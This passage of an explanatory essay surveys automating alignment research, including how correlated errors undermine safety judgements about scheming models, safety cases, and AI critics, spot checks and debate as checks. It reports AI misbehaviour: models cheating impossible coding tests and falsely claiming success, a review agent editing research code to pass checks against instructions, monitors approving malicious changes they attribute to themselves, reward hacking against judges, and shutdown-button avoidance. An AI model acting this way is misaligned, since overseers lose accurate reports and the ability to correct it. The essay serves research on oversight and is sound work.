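The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, wants to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour, in enough detail to predict that behaviour without running them. One can find out how often two dice add up to 7 by throwing them thousands of times, or by working out that 6 of the 36 combinations do. Developers currently learn about models by the first method. ARC wants an equivalent of the second, because sampling reveals little about inputs unlike any in the sample.

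In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director writes that the plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which the director gives less than even odds. The director thinks the bottleneck is probably being able to find explanations at all, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

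ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and the organisation is hiring someone to lead the automation of its technical work. Its director is more doubtful about letting AI systems set the direction of research, because their conceptual work may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance.

ARC's problem is therefore mainly one of ideas, but its results can be checked better than those of most theory. If someone claims to have deduced a network's average output from its weights, others can run the network many times and compare. ARC has turned part of the problem into a public contest, in which entrants try to improve its methods for estimating the behaviour of small networks with random weights. Agents could work on the contest in much the same way as they worked on weak-to-strong supervision. Even if they succeeded, it would still be a large step to extend the methods to trained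 networks, and then to inputs nobody can sample.

tukamilano (2026) reports a delay at a different step in a much smaller project, a system to develop whole areas of mathematics in Lean automatically. The system can produce results, but the developer does not yet have a good way to make it write clean, well-motivated definitions like those in Mathlib, and sometimes loses track of what the output is doing. This is one person's experience, from March, but it fits the division of labour in the table, because Lean can reject a bad proof but cannot reject a definition for being pointless.

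### The case that definitions are the scarce part

Some theorists would say that this section concentrates too much on checking. In their view, the field lacks the right concepts, and a better way of checking the wrong ones would achieve little. *Agent foundations*, an essay on the mathematical study of agents, explains that researchers in the area are still working out which mathematical objects to study. MATS, a research training programme, looks for theory fellows willing to work on problems where "the right formalization is itself part of the work".

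Mathematicians have similar complaints about their own field. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes an unwritten rule that definitions are "worth zero points", however much later work depends on them. *Earned Democratization* quotes the First Proof team as saying that most of the important parts of modern research involve working out what the question is. The team's test did not cover choosing questions, formulating definitions or developing new theories, so the models' success on it is no evidence that they can do those things.

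The definition of alignment is itself hard to check. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer in 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, this would have looked aligned. If transformers later did great harm, a definition based on consequences would make the same action misaligned in retrospect. A better proof would not settle which definition to use.

An agent can write a hundred definitions of corrigibility in an afternoon, but it is hard to tell whether any of them is good, so a lack of ideas may not be why definitions are scarce. People can do some of this checking by listing in advance what a good definition must achieve. Carey used such a list, from earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible machine should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, should not prevent anyone from pressing the button or press it itself, and should build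 other machines only if they also obey shutdown commands.

The list quickly showed that several plausible fixes fail. When Carey gave the machine a large reward for shutting down, it shut itself down even when it was working properly. When the reward for shutting down only matched what the machine would otherwise have expected, it behaved well if avoiding the button reduced its reward, but avoided the button if doing so increased its reward even slightly. Each failure takes a few lines to confirm.

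An AI system could test thousands of candidate definitions against the same list of requirements, and people would only have to examine the ones that pass. That would help wherever theorists can say what they want before they have a definition of it. It would not produce a concept that nobody has thought to ask for, and the theorists who call ideas the scarce part seem to be right about that. But the list came from people thinking about what could go wrong with a shutdown button, and an agent that found a fifth requirement would be contributing an idea that others could check in an afternoon.

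## Combining many results into one safety judgement

A developer deciding whether to release a model may have results from all four kinds of research. Suppose a training method has lowered the model's deception score, an interpretability study has found no hidden goal, an evaluation has run 3,000 trials without a failure, and a theorem covers how the model should respond to shutdown. All of these results can be correct while the model is still dangerous. The deception score may be a poor guide to what the model does when it has something to gain. And if researchers used the same auditing tool to choose the training method and to score the evaluation, a blind spot in the tool weakens both results. Someone has to judge how much each result is worth and how much the results depend on the same tools or assumptions.

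Bowkis and colleagues call the result of combining many findings into one safety judgement an overall safety assessment. It can be a formal argument, a risk report or one person's opinion. They argued in May 2026 that automated research could produce a badly wrong assessment even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from a plan that many people in the field take seriously. Agents help people align a slightly more capable generation of agents, which then helps align the one after that. Before each step, people estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They want the estimate to be both low and calibrated. If a calibrated method puts many models at a 2% risk, about 2% of them are scheming.

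The assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge the new model's own research, so a mistake can pass from one generation of models to the next. If ten successive assessments each have an independent 2% risk of approving a scheming model, the chance that at least one does so is 18%.

The next premise is that researchers can measure alignment only through proxies, and people have no reliable way to check a judgement about what those proxies indicate about alignment.

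Bowkis and colleagues argue that the uncertainties in different results are correlated. Their example is ten papers that all rely on the persona selection model, the theory that a language model learns many characters from its training data and later training selects one of them. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers lose their value as evidence. Correlation can also come from agents that share weights and training data, or from human reviewers who share a bias.

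Some overlaps between papers are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique, but others can't be found by comparing papers two at a time. Suppose someone tosses two coins and records whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. An assessor who looked only at pairs would count three independent facts when there are two. The overlap can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at the same time.

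The last premise is that some errors may be discovered only after deployment, when it is too late to correct them. Charlie Griffin calls tasks with this problem "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the Institute's alignment team. An agent trying to make a model faster can run the model and time it, but there is no equally safe way to find out whether a powerful model would seize control if it had the chance.

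Together, these premises show how an assessment could be wrong even if every paper behind it reported its results correctly. They don't show how wrong it would be, which depends on the amount of overlap.

### Ten studies and one shared assumption

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the overlap can matter. The odds that a model is scheming start out even. Ten studies examine the model, and each gives a reassuring result with probability 0.9 if the model is not scheming and 0.3 if it is. All ten results are reassuring.

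If the studies are independent, a model that is not scheming has a 0.9¹⁰ (about 0.35) probability of producing ten reassuring results, and a scheming model has a 0.3¹⁰ (about 0.000006) probability. The first probability is 59,049 times the second, so ten reassuring results lower the probability of scheming from 50% to about 0.002%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rest on a false assumption, in which case each is reassuring with probability 0.9 whether or not the model is scheming. For a scheming model, the probability of ten reassuring results becomes

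0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

This is a tenth of the figure for a model that is not scheming, so the odds are 10 to 1 and the probability of scheming is 1/11, or about 9%. (If a false assumption made every study reassuring with certainty, about 19% would remain.)

| Reassuring studies | Probability of scheming if independent | With a 10% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
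| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

After about five studies, more of the same kind barely lower the probability of scheming. The ten good results even raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 18%, because a scheming model would almost never pass all ten studies if the assumption were true. One further study of the same quality that doesn't need the assumption would bring the probability of scheming down to 3.2%. Work on the assumption that reduced the chance of it being false to 1% would help even more, bringing the probability of scheming down to about 1%.

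The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began at 10% instead of 50% would end at 1.1%, which is still thousands of times the figure for independent studies.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, it is one in ten. They also compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways they might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capability, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes. Their analysis is theoretical, so it identifies possible overlaps but doesn't measure them.

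### Five reasons to expect hidden errors in AI research

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people also make correlated mistakes. They give five reasons why errors in AI-made research may be harder to spot, and the evidence for these reasons varies a good deal.

Most of the evidence concerns their claim that AI-made research is more correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

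9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. But the comparison favours people because their majority defined the correct answer, so a mistake shared by most of them would count as correct.

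Those models are now old, but newer ones may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of this increase.

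Using a second developer's model as a check may therefore help less than one would hope. If two checkers each accept a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share that both accept is

*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims (*p* = 10%) and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. That share rises to 3.3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 4.2% if the correlation is 0.36. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports these correlations for one type of truth probe, with 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the experiments, using models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both probes accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the share rose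 slightly.

These experiments make it unreasonable to assume, without evidence, that mistakes in different AI-written alignment papers are independent. They don't measure how often two such papers share a mistake, because they all used short questions with known answers.

A second reason is the volume of research, which is already large. The agents in the August training study tried 1,601 methods, far more than people could examine closely. Bowkis and colleagues predict that a large body of evidence will contain overlaps too complex to notice. Having many results also makes selection a problem. If agents ran 100 studies like those in the calculation on a scheming model, about 30 would be reassuring, and a reader who saw only ten of those 30 would have what looked like overwhelming evidence of safety.

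Agents may also make mistakes that humans wouldn't make and reviewers don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it. The First Proof team found errors of this inhuman kind in AI-written proofs, which is some evidence for the claim, though it comes from mathematics rather than alignment.

There is partial evidence that optimisation pressure from training on human approval leaves the errors that people are least likely to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Models therefore sometimes present failure as success, but people can still catch many such cases fairly easily. The prediction that later errors will be harder to catch is difficult to test on real research because nobody can count the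 errors that everyone missed.

The remaining reason, which is entirely a prediction, is that an alignment solution for a superintelligent system might depend on arguments no human can follow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is a partial precedent, since the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it before mathematicians understood it. They could do so because several programs had checked every step, but no comparable check exists for an argument about a model's goals.

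### What safety cases can represent

Engineers in other fields have long had to combine different kinds of evidence. One of their tools is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies one whose main claim is that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim depends on two others: that the model would not make conventional attackers more effective, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Each of these depends on further claims, which are ultimately supported by the results of particular tests.

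To be 95% confident in a safety judgement that depends on seven independent components, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the whole would be only about 70%.

This multiplication assumes that the components are independent. A cautious alternative is to add up the doubts, which doesn't require independence. Seven doubts of 0.7% then make a total of at most 4.9%. For arguments whose steps are not strictly deductive, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend adding doubts in *Assurance 2.0*, the method Barrett's team used.

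When claims tend to be true or false together, a safety case that needs all of them is stronger, but a case that needs only one of them is weaker. Suppose a case needs two claims, each 90% likely to be true. The probability that both are true is 81% if they are independent, and 90% if they are always true or false together. Now suppose either claim would be enough by itself. The probability that at least one is true is 99% if they are independent, but only 90% if they are always true or false together. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might make high confidence easier to reach, but this holds only to the extent that the arguments really differ.

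A Bayesian network can represent the overlap. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact, arrows to the facts that depend on it, and a table of probabilities for each node. The ten-study calculation is a small example, with one node for whether the model is scheming, another for whether the shared assumption is true, and arrows from both to all ten studies. Once the tables are filled in, a computer can calculate the probability of scheming from any mixture of good and bad results.

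People have to supply everything in the diagram. Each study in the example needs four probabilities, one for each combination of whether the AI is scheming and whether the study's assumption is true. If a study depended on five assumptions, it would need 64, and ten such studies would need 640. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out that even a single piece of evidence for a single claim requires people to judge both how believable the claim is if the evidence holds and how believable it is if the evidence does not.

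Bloomfield and Rushby consider it "seldom credible" that experts can supply the full set of probabilities. They cite a review of 12 methods for putting numbers on confidence in such arguments, five of them based on Bayesian networks. The reviewers got implausible results from all 12 by changing the numbers in the inventors' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby still use Bayesian networks, but only for individual steps of an argument.

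Barrett and colleagues tried using language models as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, which collects and refines a panel's estimates. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But models often share errors, so a panel of them could produce the same wrong number every time.

A network also can't contain an assumption that nobody has thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby add a claim that stands for "other doubts", which at least keeps the gap visible. Someone must still estimate how likely those doubts are, and in the ten-study example that guess almost entirely determines the result. If the assessor puts the chance of a false shared assumption at 1%, the result is about 1%, and if they put it at 20%, the result is about 17%.

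For now, safety cases therefore seem more useful for finding overlaps than for calculating a final probability. Barrett's team also found credible numbers hard to obtain, but trying to produce them could still improve the case because it made people look for specific doubts. The team recommends that some of those people come from outside the company.

### Human research, staged release and decisive tests

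One objection is that all this applies equally to human research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a small pilot that Navaie coded alone, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* argues that human science is still more trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, a protection that would be lost if one model did most of a field's work. But if Navaie's pilot is representative, alignment research has little of that protection to lose. The objection is a good reason to look for shared assumptions in human papers as well, but it does little to reduce the concern about AI papers.

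Leike's *Alignment is not solved* is more hopeful about gradual progress, predicting that automated researchers will emerge through many small improvements, so developers can adjust their safeguards at each step. Developers can also release a model to a few users first. How much this helps depends on how likely a scheming model is to reveal itself. If it had a 50% chance of doing so during a limited release, seeing no scheming would reduce the 9.1% risk in the example to 4.8%. If it was waiting for a better opportunity and had only a 5% chance, the risk would still be 8.7%. Staged release therefore works well for exposing carelessness and ordinary faults, but much less well against the patient scheming that most concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

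Leike also suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. That would catch lucky results and some coding errors, but not a false assumption that every replication shares.

A single experiment that settled whether a model is scheming would avoid most of these problems. Bowkis and colleagues place this at one end of a range, with a body of evidence that people can only judge as a whole at the other. The fewer results an assessment needs, the less overlap there is to model. An agent could pick the few most important papers, but people would then have to trust its choice.

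If a model is as likely to be scheming as not, a single test can lower the odds of scheming to one in a thousand only if a scheming model would pass it about a thousand times less often than a harmless one. No behavioural test comes close to this if the model can recognise the test and behave well. One experiment can much more easily show that a model is dangerous, because a single clear, confirmed case of scheming outweighs any number of clean results. Developers can therefore reasonably stop a release because of one experiment, but they will need several kinds of evidence to approve a release.

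## Ways to make checking cheaper, and where they fail

A developer who wants several kinds of evidence before releasing a model needs someone to check each piece, and many of the checks described so far take hours of expert time. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce that time. Machines can do some of the work, such as rerunning an experiment, with almost no human help. Other methods only help a person reach a judgement, and people need that help most when deciding what a result means for safety.

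### Rerunning the work

Reviewers of AI papers rarely have time to run the code, so they mostly judge the written account. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that assess interpretability research by running its code.

The agents work through pass-or-fail checklists. For coherence, they compare the research plan with the code, and the conclusions with the results. For reproducibility, they run the code, and then an agent in a fresh session repeats the experiment from the plan and the code. That agent can't see the original report, so it can't copy the expected numbers. For generalisability, an agent tests whether the finding holds on another model or on new data, with up to three attempts to find a suitable case.

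The researchers tried MechEvalAgent on 30 pieces of research. In ten, an AI agent had replicated a known result, such as the Mary and John circuit. In another ten, an agent had investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories that human researchers had published with their papers. Over 90% of the 30 had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure.

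These figures sound worse than they are, because one failed check was enough to count, and a check counted as failed if it failed in any of three runs. Many failures were also crashes that the research agent went on to fix. Other failures undermined the conclusion. In one replication of the Mary and John circuit, the agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the circuit, although the circuit by itself scored −4.2% of the full model's result, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name. In a study of acronyms, the agent calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples without saying so. The correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset, so the shortcut happened to make the result look weaker, but a reader of the report could not have known that.

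Three of MechEvalAgent's authors assessed the same research as the tool, using the same checklists, with one person assigned to each piece. They took 2.2 hours on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's work and about an hour for a repository written by people. The tool agreed with them on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 faults they found, and 51 others. When it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average. Random guessing would match a pass-or-fail verdict half the time, so nearly all of the tool's value comes from being able to run the code.

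The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. MechEvalAgent found 77% of the faults that people found. If it also found 77% of all faults, its total of 118 implies that there were about 153. The two lists together contain 138, so about 15 would have escaped both. The true number is probably higher, because a fault that is hard for an agent to notice is often hard for a person too. But some of the 51 faults that only the agents found may be disagreements about the checklist. For example, the agents marked repeated blocks of code as redundant, and the human assessors did not.

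The human judgments are a weak baseline for this comparison because only one person assessed each piece. We don't know how often two experts would have agreed, so it is hard to say how good 80% is. The same three authors also rated the quality of the tool's verdicts, at above 4.7 out of 5.

In early runs, the tool sometimes edited the research code to make a check pass, although its instructions forbade this, and the researchers had to restrict its access to the files. It also sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. Chenhao Tan, a member of the team, said in a 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the team did not yet know how to evaluate such an evaluator.

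MechEvalAgent mainly checks whether a result reproduces. It also tests, to a limited extent, whether a result holds elsewhere, although people considered some of those tests too shallow. It can expose an invalid method if the problem is visible in the code, as when a "validation" step only checked whether a component was on the list of components the agent had proposed. It doesn't assess what a finding means for safety. Even so, a person would have needed about 3,500 hours to check the 1,601 methods in the August training study at 2.2 hours each, so a tool that checks reproducibility well saves a lot of time.

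### AI critics

Faithfully rerunning a flawed experiment reproduces the flawed result, so checking whether a method is valid requires a reader who looks for flaws. AI critics can do some of that reading.

Goodfire uses AI critics in three ways. One critic reads a finished experiment and lists its errors and limitations. Another follows an agent as it works and intervenes when the agent takes a shortcut. A third runs on a different model, and researchers can ask it about a session in progress. In one session, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

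Goodfire gives examples rather than success rates. The closest figure from practice is Anthropic's estimate, mentioned earlier, that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. That is better than it sounds, because those bugs had all got past the company's engineers. But the estimate leaves out false alarms and covers only bugs that caused a visible incident. Making the same estimate for alignment research would require a list of past results that later proved wrong.

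Researchers can create a list of known errors by planting them in papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all 11 together caught 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from using different systems. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found similar results in papers from eight subject areas, where the best setup caught 71.6% of planted errors and six models together caught 83.3%.

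In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every reviewer missed were omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and published the best one. A careful human reviewer would probably ask about this, but none of the AI reviewers did.

Critics do better with tools that supply something the model lacks. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 astrophysics and machine-learning papers. With the same detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading alone, and 91% when it could also run code. The researchers' own system, which has to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 47% of the false citations in the astrophysics papers, and no other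 reviewer caught more than 27%. Its advantage on citations disappeared on machine-learning papers, apparently because the models already knew the literature. Most reviewers had false-positive rates below 10%.

None of these papers was about alignment, and nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones researchers make. The results still suggest giving a critic for alignment work the code, the raw data and the cited papers, and asking it separately what is missing.

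### When the critic shares the author's mistakes

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains why having a second AI review code may add little. A reviewer that has only the code can only compare the code with itself, so it can't tell whether the code does what its author was asked to do. A reviewer from the same model family as the author also learned from the same data and rewards, so it will probably make the same assumptions.

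Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured this with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session and without knowing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than the other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model accepts half of the other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 70% of its own, and 8.53 means 90%. Having a model answer the question afresh did not help much, because its new answer matched or was compatible with its old error 79% of the time.

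*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models also rate an action as safer and more correct when they attribute it to themselves. In one setting, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction. Hiding who did the work can reduce this effect, but it can't remove the problem that Jin and colleagues found, because their models were not told whose answers they were judging.

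Checking work with a different model from the one that wrote it seems to help, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the models being different. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), reviewers looked for 150 planted errors in code and documents written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may have been the better reviewer.

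Judges from different developers also make some of the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-made labels for shopping sites, reports that judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Adding judges soon stops helping, because the formula for independent votes approaches 1/*ρ* as the panel grows, where *ρ* is the average correlation. At the average of 0.391 that Kohli measured, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6 votes. Hossain and colleagues found that judges given different styles of prompt still shared errors.

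This is consistent with Litvak's result, where pooling 11 reviewers raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, because that result comes from a search for faults rather than a vote. In a search, one reviewer's catch is enough, since a person can then confirm it. In a vote on whether a paper is sound, the reviewers that miss the same fault outvote the one that noticed it. Several models are therefore worth using to collect objections, but a group should not count their approvals as independent.

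### Random spot checks

A group that can't check every result by hand can check a random sample. If 5% of results are faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen results are all sound is 0.95^*n*. For 59 results this is 4.9%, so 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty result. The number of checks needed is nearly the same for 2,000 results as for 2 million, which makes spot checks attractive when agents produce results quickly. At 2.2 hours each, 59 checks would take one person about three weeks.

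The sample can address any of the four questions, depending on what the checkers do with it. Its main benefit is an early warning that something is wrong with the way the agents work, which may lead people to a cause that many of the faults share. But sampling leaves most of the faulty results in place. If 1,000 results include 50 faulty ones, a sample of 59 will contain about three of them, and about 47 will remain.

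The calculation assumes that checkers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only a share *r* of faults, each check finds one with probability 0.05 × *r*, so more checks are needed.

| Share of faults that checkers recognise | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Hours at 2.2 per check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 130 |
| 50% | 119 | 262 |
| 10% | 598 | 1,316 |
| 0% | No number is enough | No limit |

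The case in the bottom row is realistic. All 11 of Litvak's AI reviewers missed the same seven omissions, so a larger sample would not have helped them find faults of that kind. Bowkis and colleagues' worry about training on human approval also applies here, because such training would leave mainly errors with a low *r*. The checkers would then report a clean sample, indistinguishable from one drawn from sound research.

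A group can estimate *r* by planting known faults in the sample and counting how many the checkers catch. The estimate is only as good as the planted faults. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models caught almost everything, which would have made AI reviewers look nearly perfect. Litvak had to make the errors subtler, largely by deleting text, before the test was informative. The test also can't include kinds of fault that nobody has thought of.

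### Debate

Checkers who can't find a fault on their own may still recognise it if someone points it out. This is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In a common version, one AI (the proposer) answers a question and argues for its answer. A second AI (the critic) reads the answer and says whether it agrees and why. The two may then reply to each other. A judge less capable than either AI decides whether the answer is right.

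Suppose the proposer claims that a probe detects lies. The judge may not notice that all the false answers in the experiment follow the same template. A critic that notices this can produce two lies with different wording that the probe misses, and the judge then only has to check two scores. Debate is therefore mainly a way to check whether a method is valid, though a critic could also attack a claim about safety.

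Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. They compared debate with a set-up in which the proposer argued its case without a critic. With three of five pairs of models, the critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference with the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. A single critique brought almost all of the benefit, and further replies added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on debate, a group could check whether its own critic is better than its judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge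 tests the critic's objections.

People may benefit from debate more reliably than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which non-experts chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when they instead heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance.

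Debate improved people's accuracy only modestly. Guessing would be right half the time, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. After the debate, people were still wrong more than 40% of the time. A weighted vote among several people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both error rates are far too high for a safety decision, so debate would have to work much better with expert judges.

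Developers can also use debate during training, where a judge's mistakes do more damage because the model learns to exploit them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model deciding which solutions to reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap.

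The steadier accuracy matters more than the extra two points because, where nobody has correct answers, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop. But debate could also be gamed. At first, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated objections. An objection to a safety argument may well need more than 150 words.

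### Splitting a judgement into parts

Task decomposition divides a hard question into easier ones. To decide whether a probe detects lies, a group might ask whether the code gives the reported score, whether the wording alone could predict the labels, and whether the probe works on another model. People or AI systems answer each part, dividing it again if it is still too hard, and then combine the answers. A group can apply this to all four questions, and the parts about reproduction are easy to automate.

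Jin and colleagues show that splitting a check can help even when one model does every part. Their method rechecks answers the model has already accepted. The model first solves the problem again without seeing its original answer, then works out what the image would have to show for the original or the new answer to be right. A fresh session looks for that detail without seeing either answer. Finally, the model decides which answer the recorded detail supports. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that also hid the original answer. The narrow question helped because it made the model look for evidence that would count against its answer, whereas a general question had mostly led it to repeat the error.

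Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, one of debate's inventors, doubt that either debate or decomposition can yet handle an overall safety assessment. One reason is that some parts will still be hard to judge. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next real model. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

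The other reason is that people have no good way to combine the answers. Debate was designed for arguments in which each step follows from the one before, so a judge can reject the whole argument after finding one false step. But in a safety assessment, each part gives a probability, and the parts overlap. In the earlier example of ten reassuring studies, people could judge every study correctly and still put the risk at 0.002% or 9%, depending on whether they noticed that all ten shared an assumption.

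The second objection is stronger. Better critics and more careful division should gradually make the individual judgements easier, but they don't provide a rule for combining them. A critic could help a good deal by pointing out a shared assumption, but the judge would still have to decide how likely that assumption is to be false.

Carlsmith has a more basic doubt about how far such methods can go, since a large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate a new piece of string theory, however finely the task was divided and however many debates they heard. Carlsmith adds that at the start people need only evaluate research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier than evaluating superhuman research.

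### Training on tasks that people can check

Developers could instead train a model on tasks with reliable answers and count on the skill carrying over to tasks without them. If the skill did carry over, they could trust the model's judgement on any of the four questions, including what a result means for safety. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model designing an experiment to reveal whether another model is honest. Nobody can grade such designs reliably, so developers might train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Both tasks require understanding what makes models behave honestly, and the predictions are easy to score.

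One objection to training a model to predict test results is that it learns only what the tests measure. If the tests miss a kind of dishonesty, the model could predict every result and still design experiments with the same gap. To find out whether the skill had carried over, people would have to grade the experiment designs, which they couldn't do in the first place.

Some people expect training on a wide range of checkable tasks to improve models' judgement in general, and point out that models already do well at tasks without clear criteria, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so models could have learned it directly from human feedback. A model's skill at writing is therefore only a weak sign that it will also judge safety evidence well.

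They suggest practising on problems whose answers someone already knows. One option is to use research that finished after the model's training data ends, so people know the results but the model doesn't. Another is to have non-experts supervise a task that experts can grade. Carlsmith's proposal to train on easy physics problems and test on harder ones follows the same approach. Such experiments could usefully show that a training method fails to carry over. If the method did carry over, developers would have better grounds for trusting it on problems that nobody can grade, but they would still be extrapolating.

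### Judging the process behind a result

The remaining approach is to evaluate the process that produced a result, which Carlsmith distinguishes from evaluating the result itself. For example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics. If they can't, they can look at the authors' reputation and how other physicists reviewed the book.

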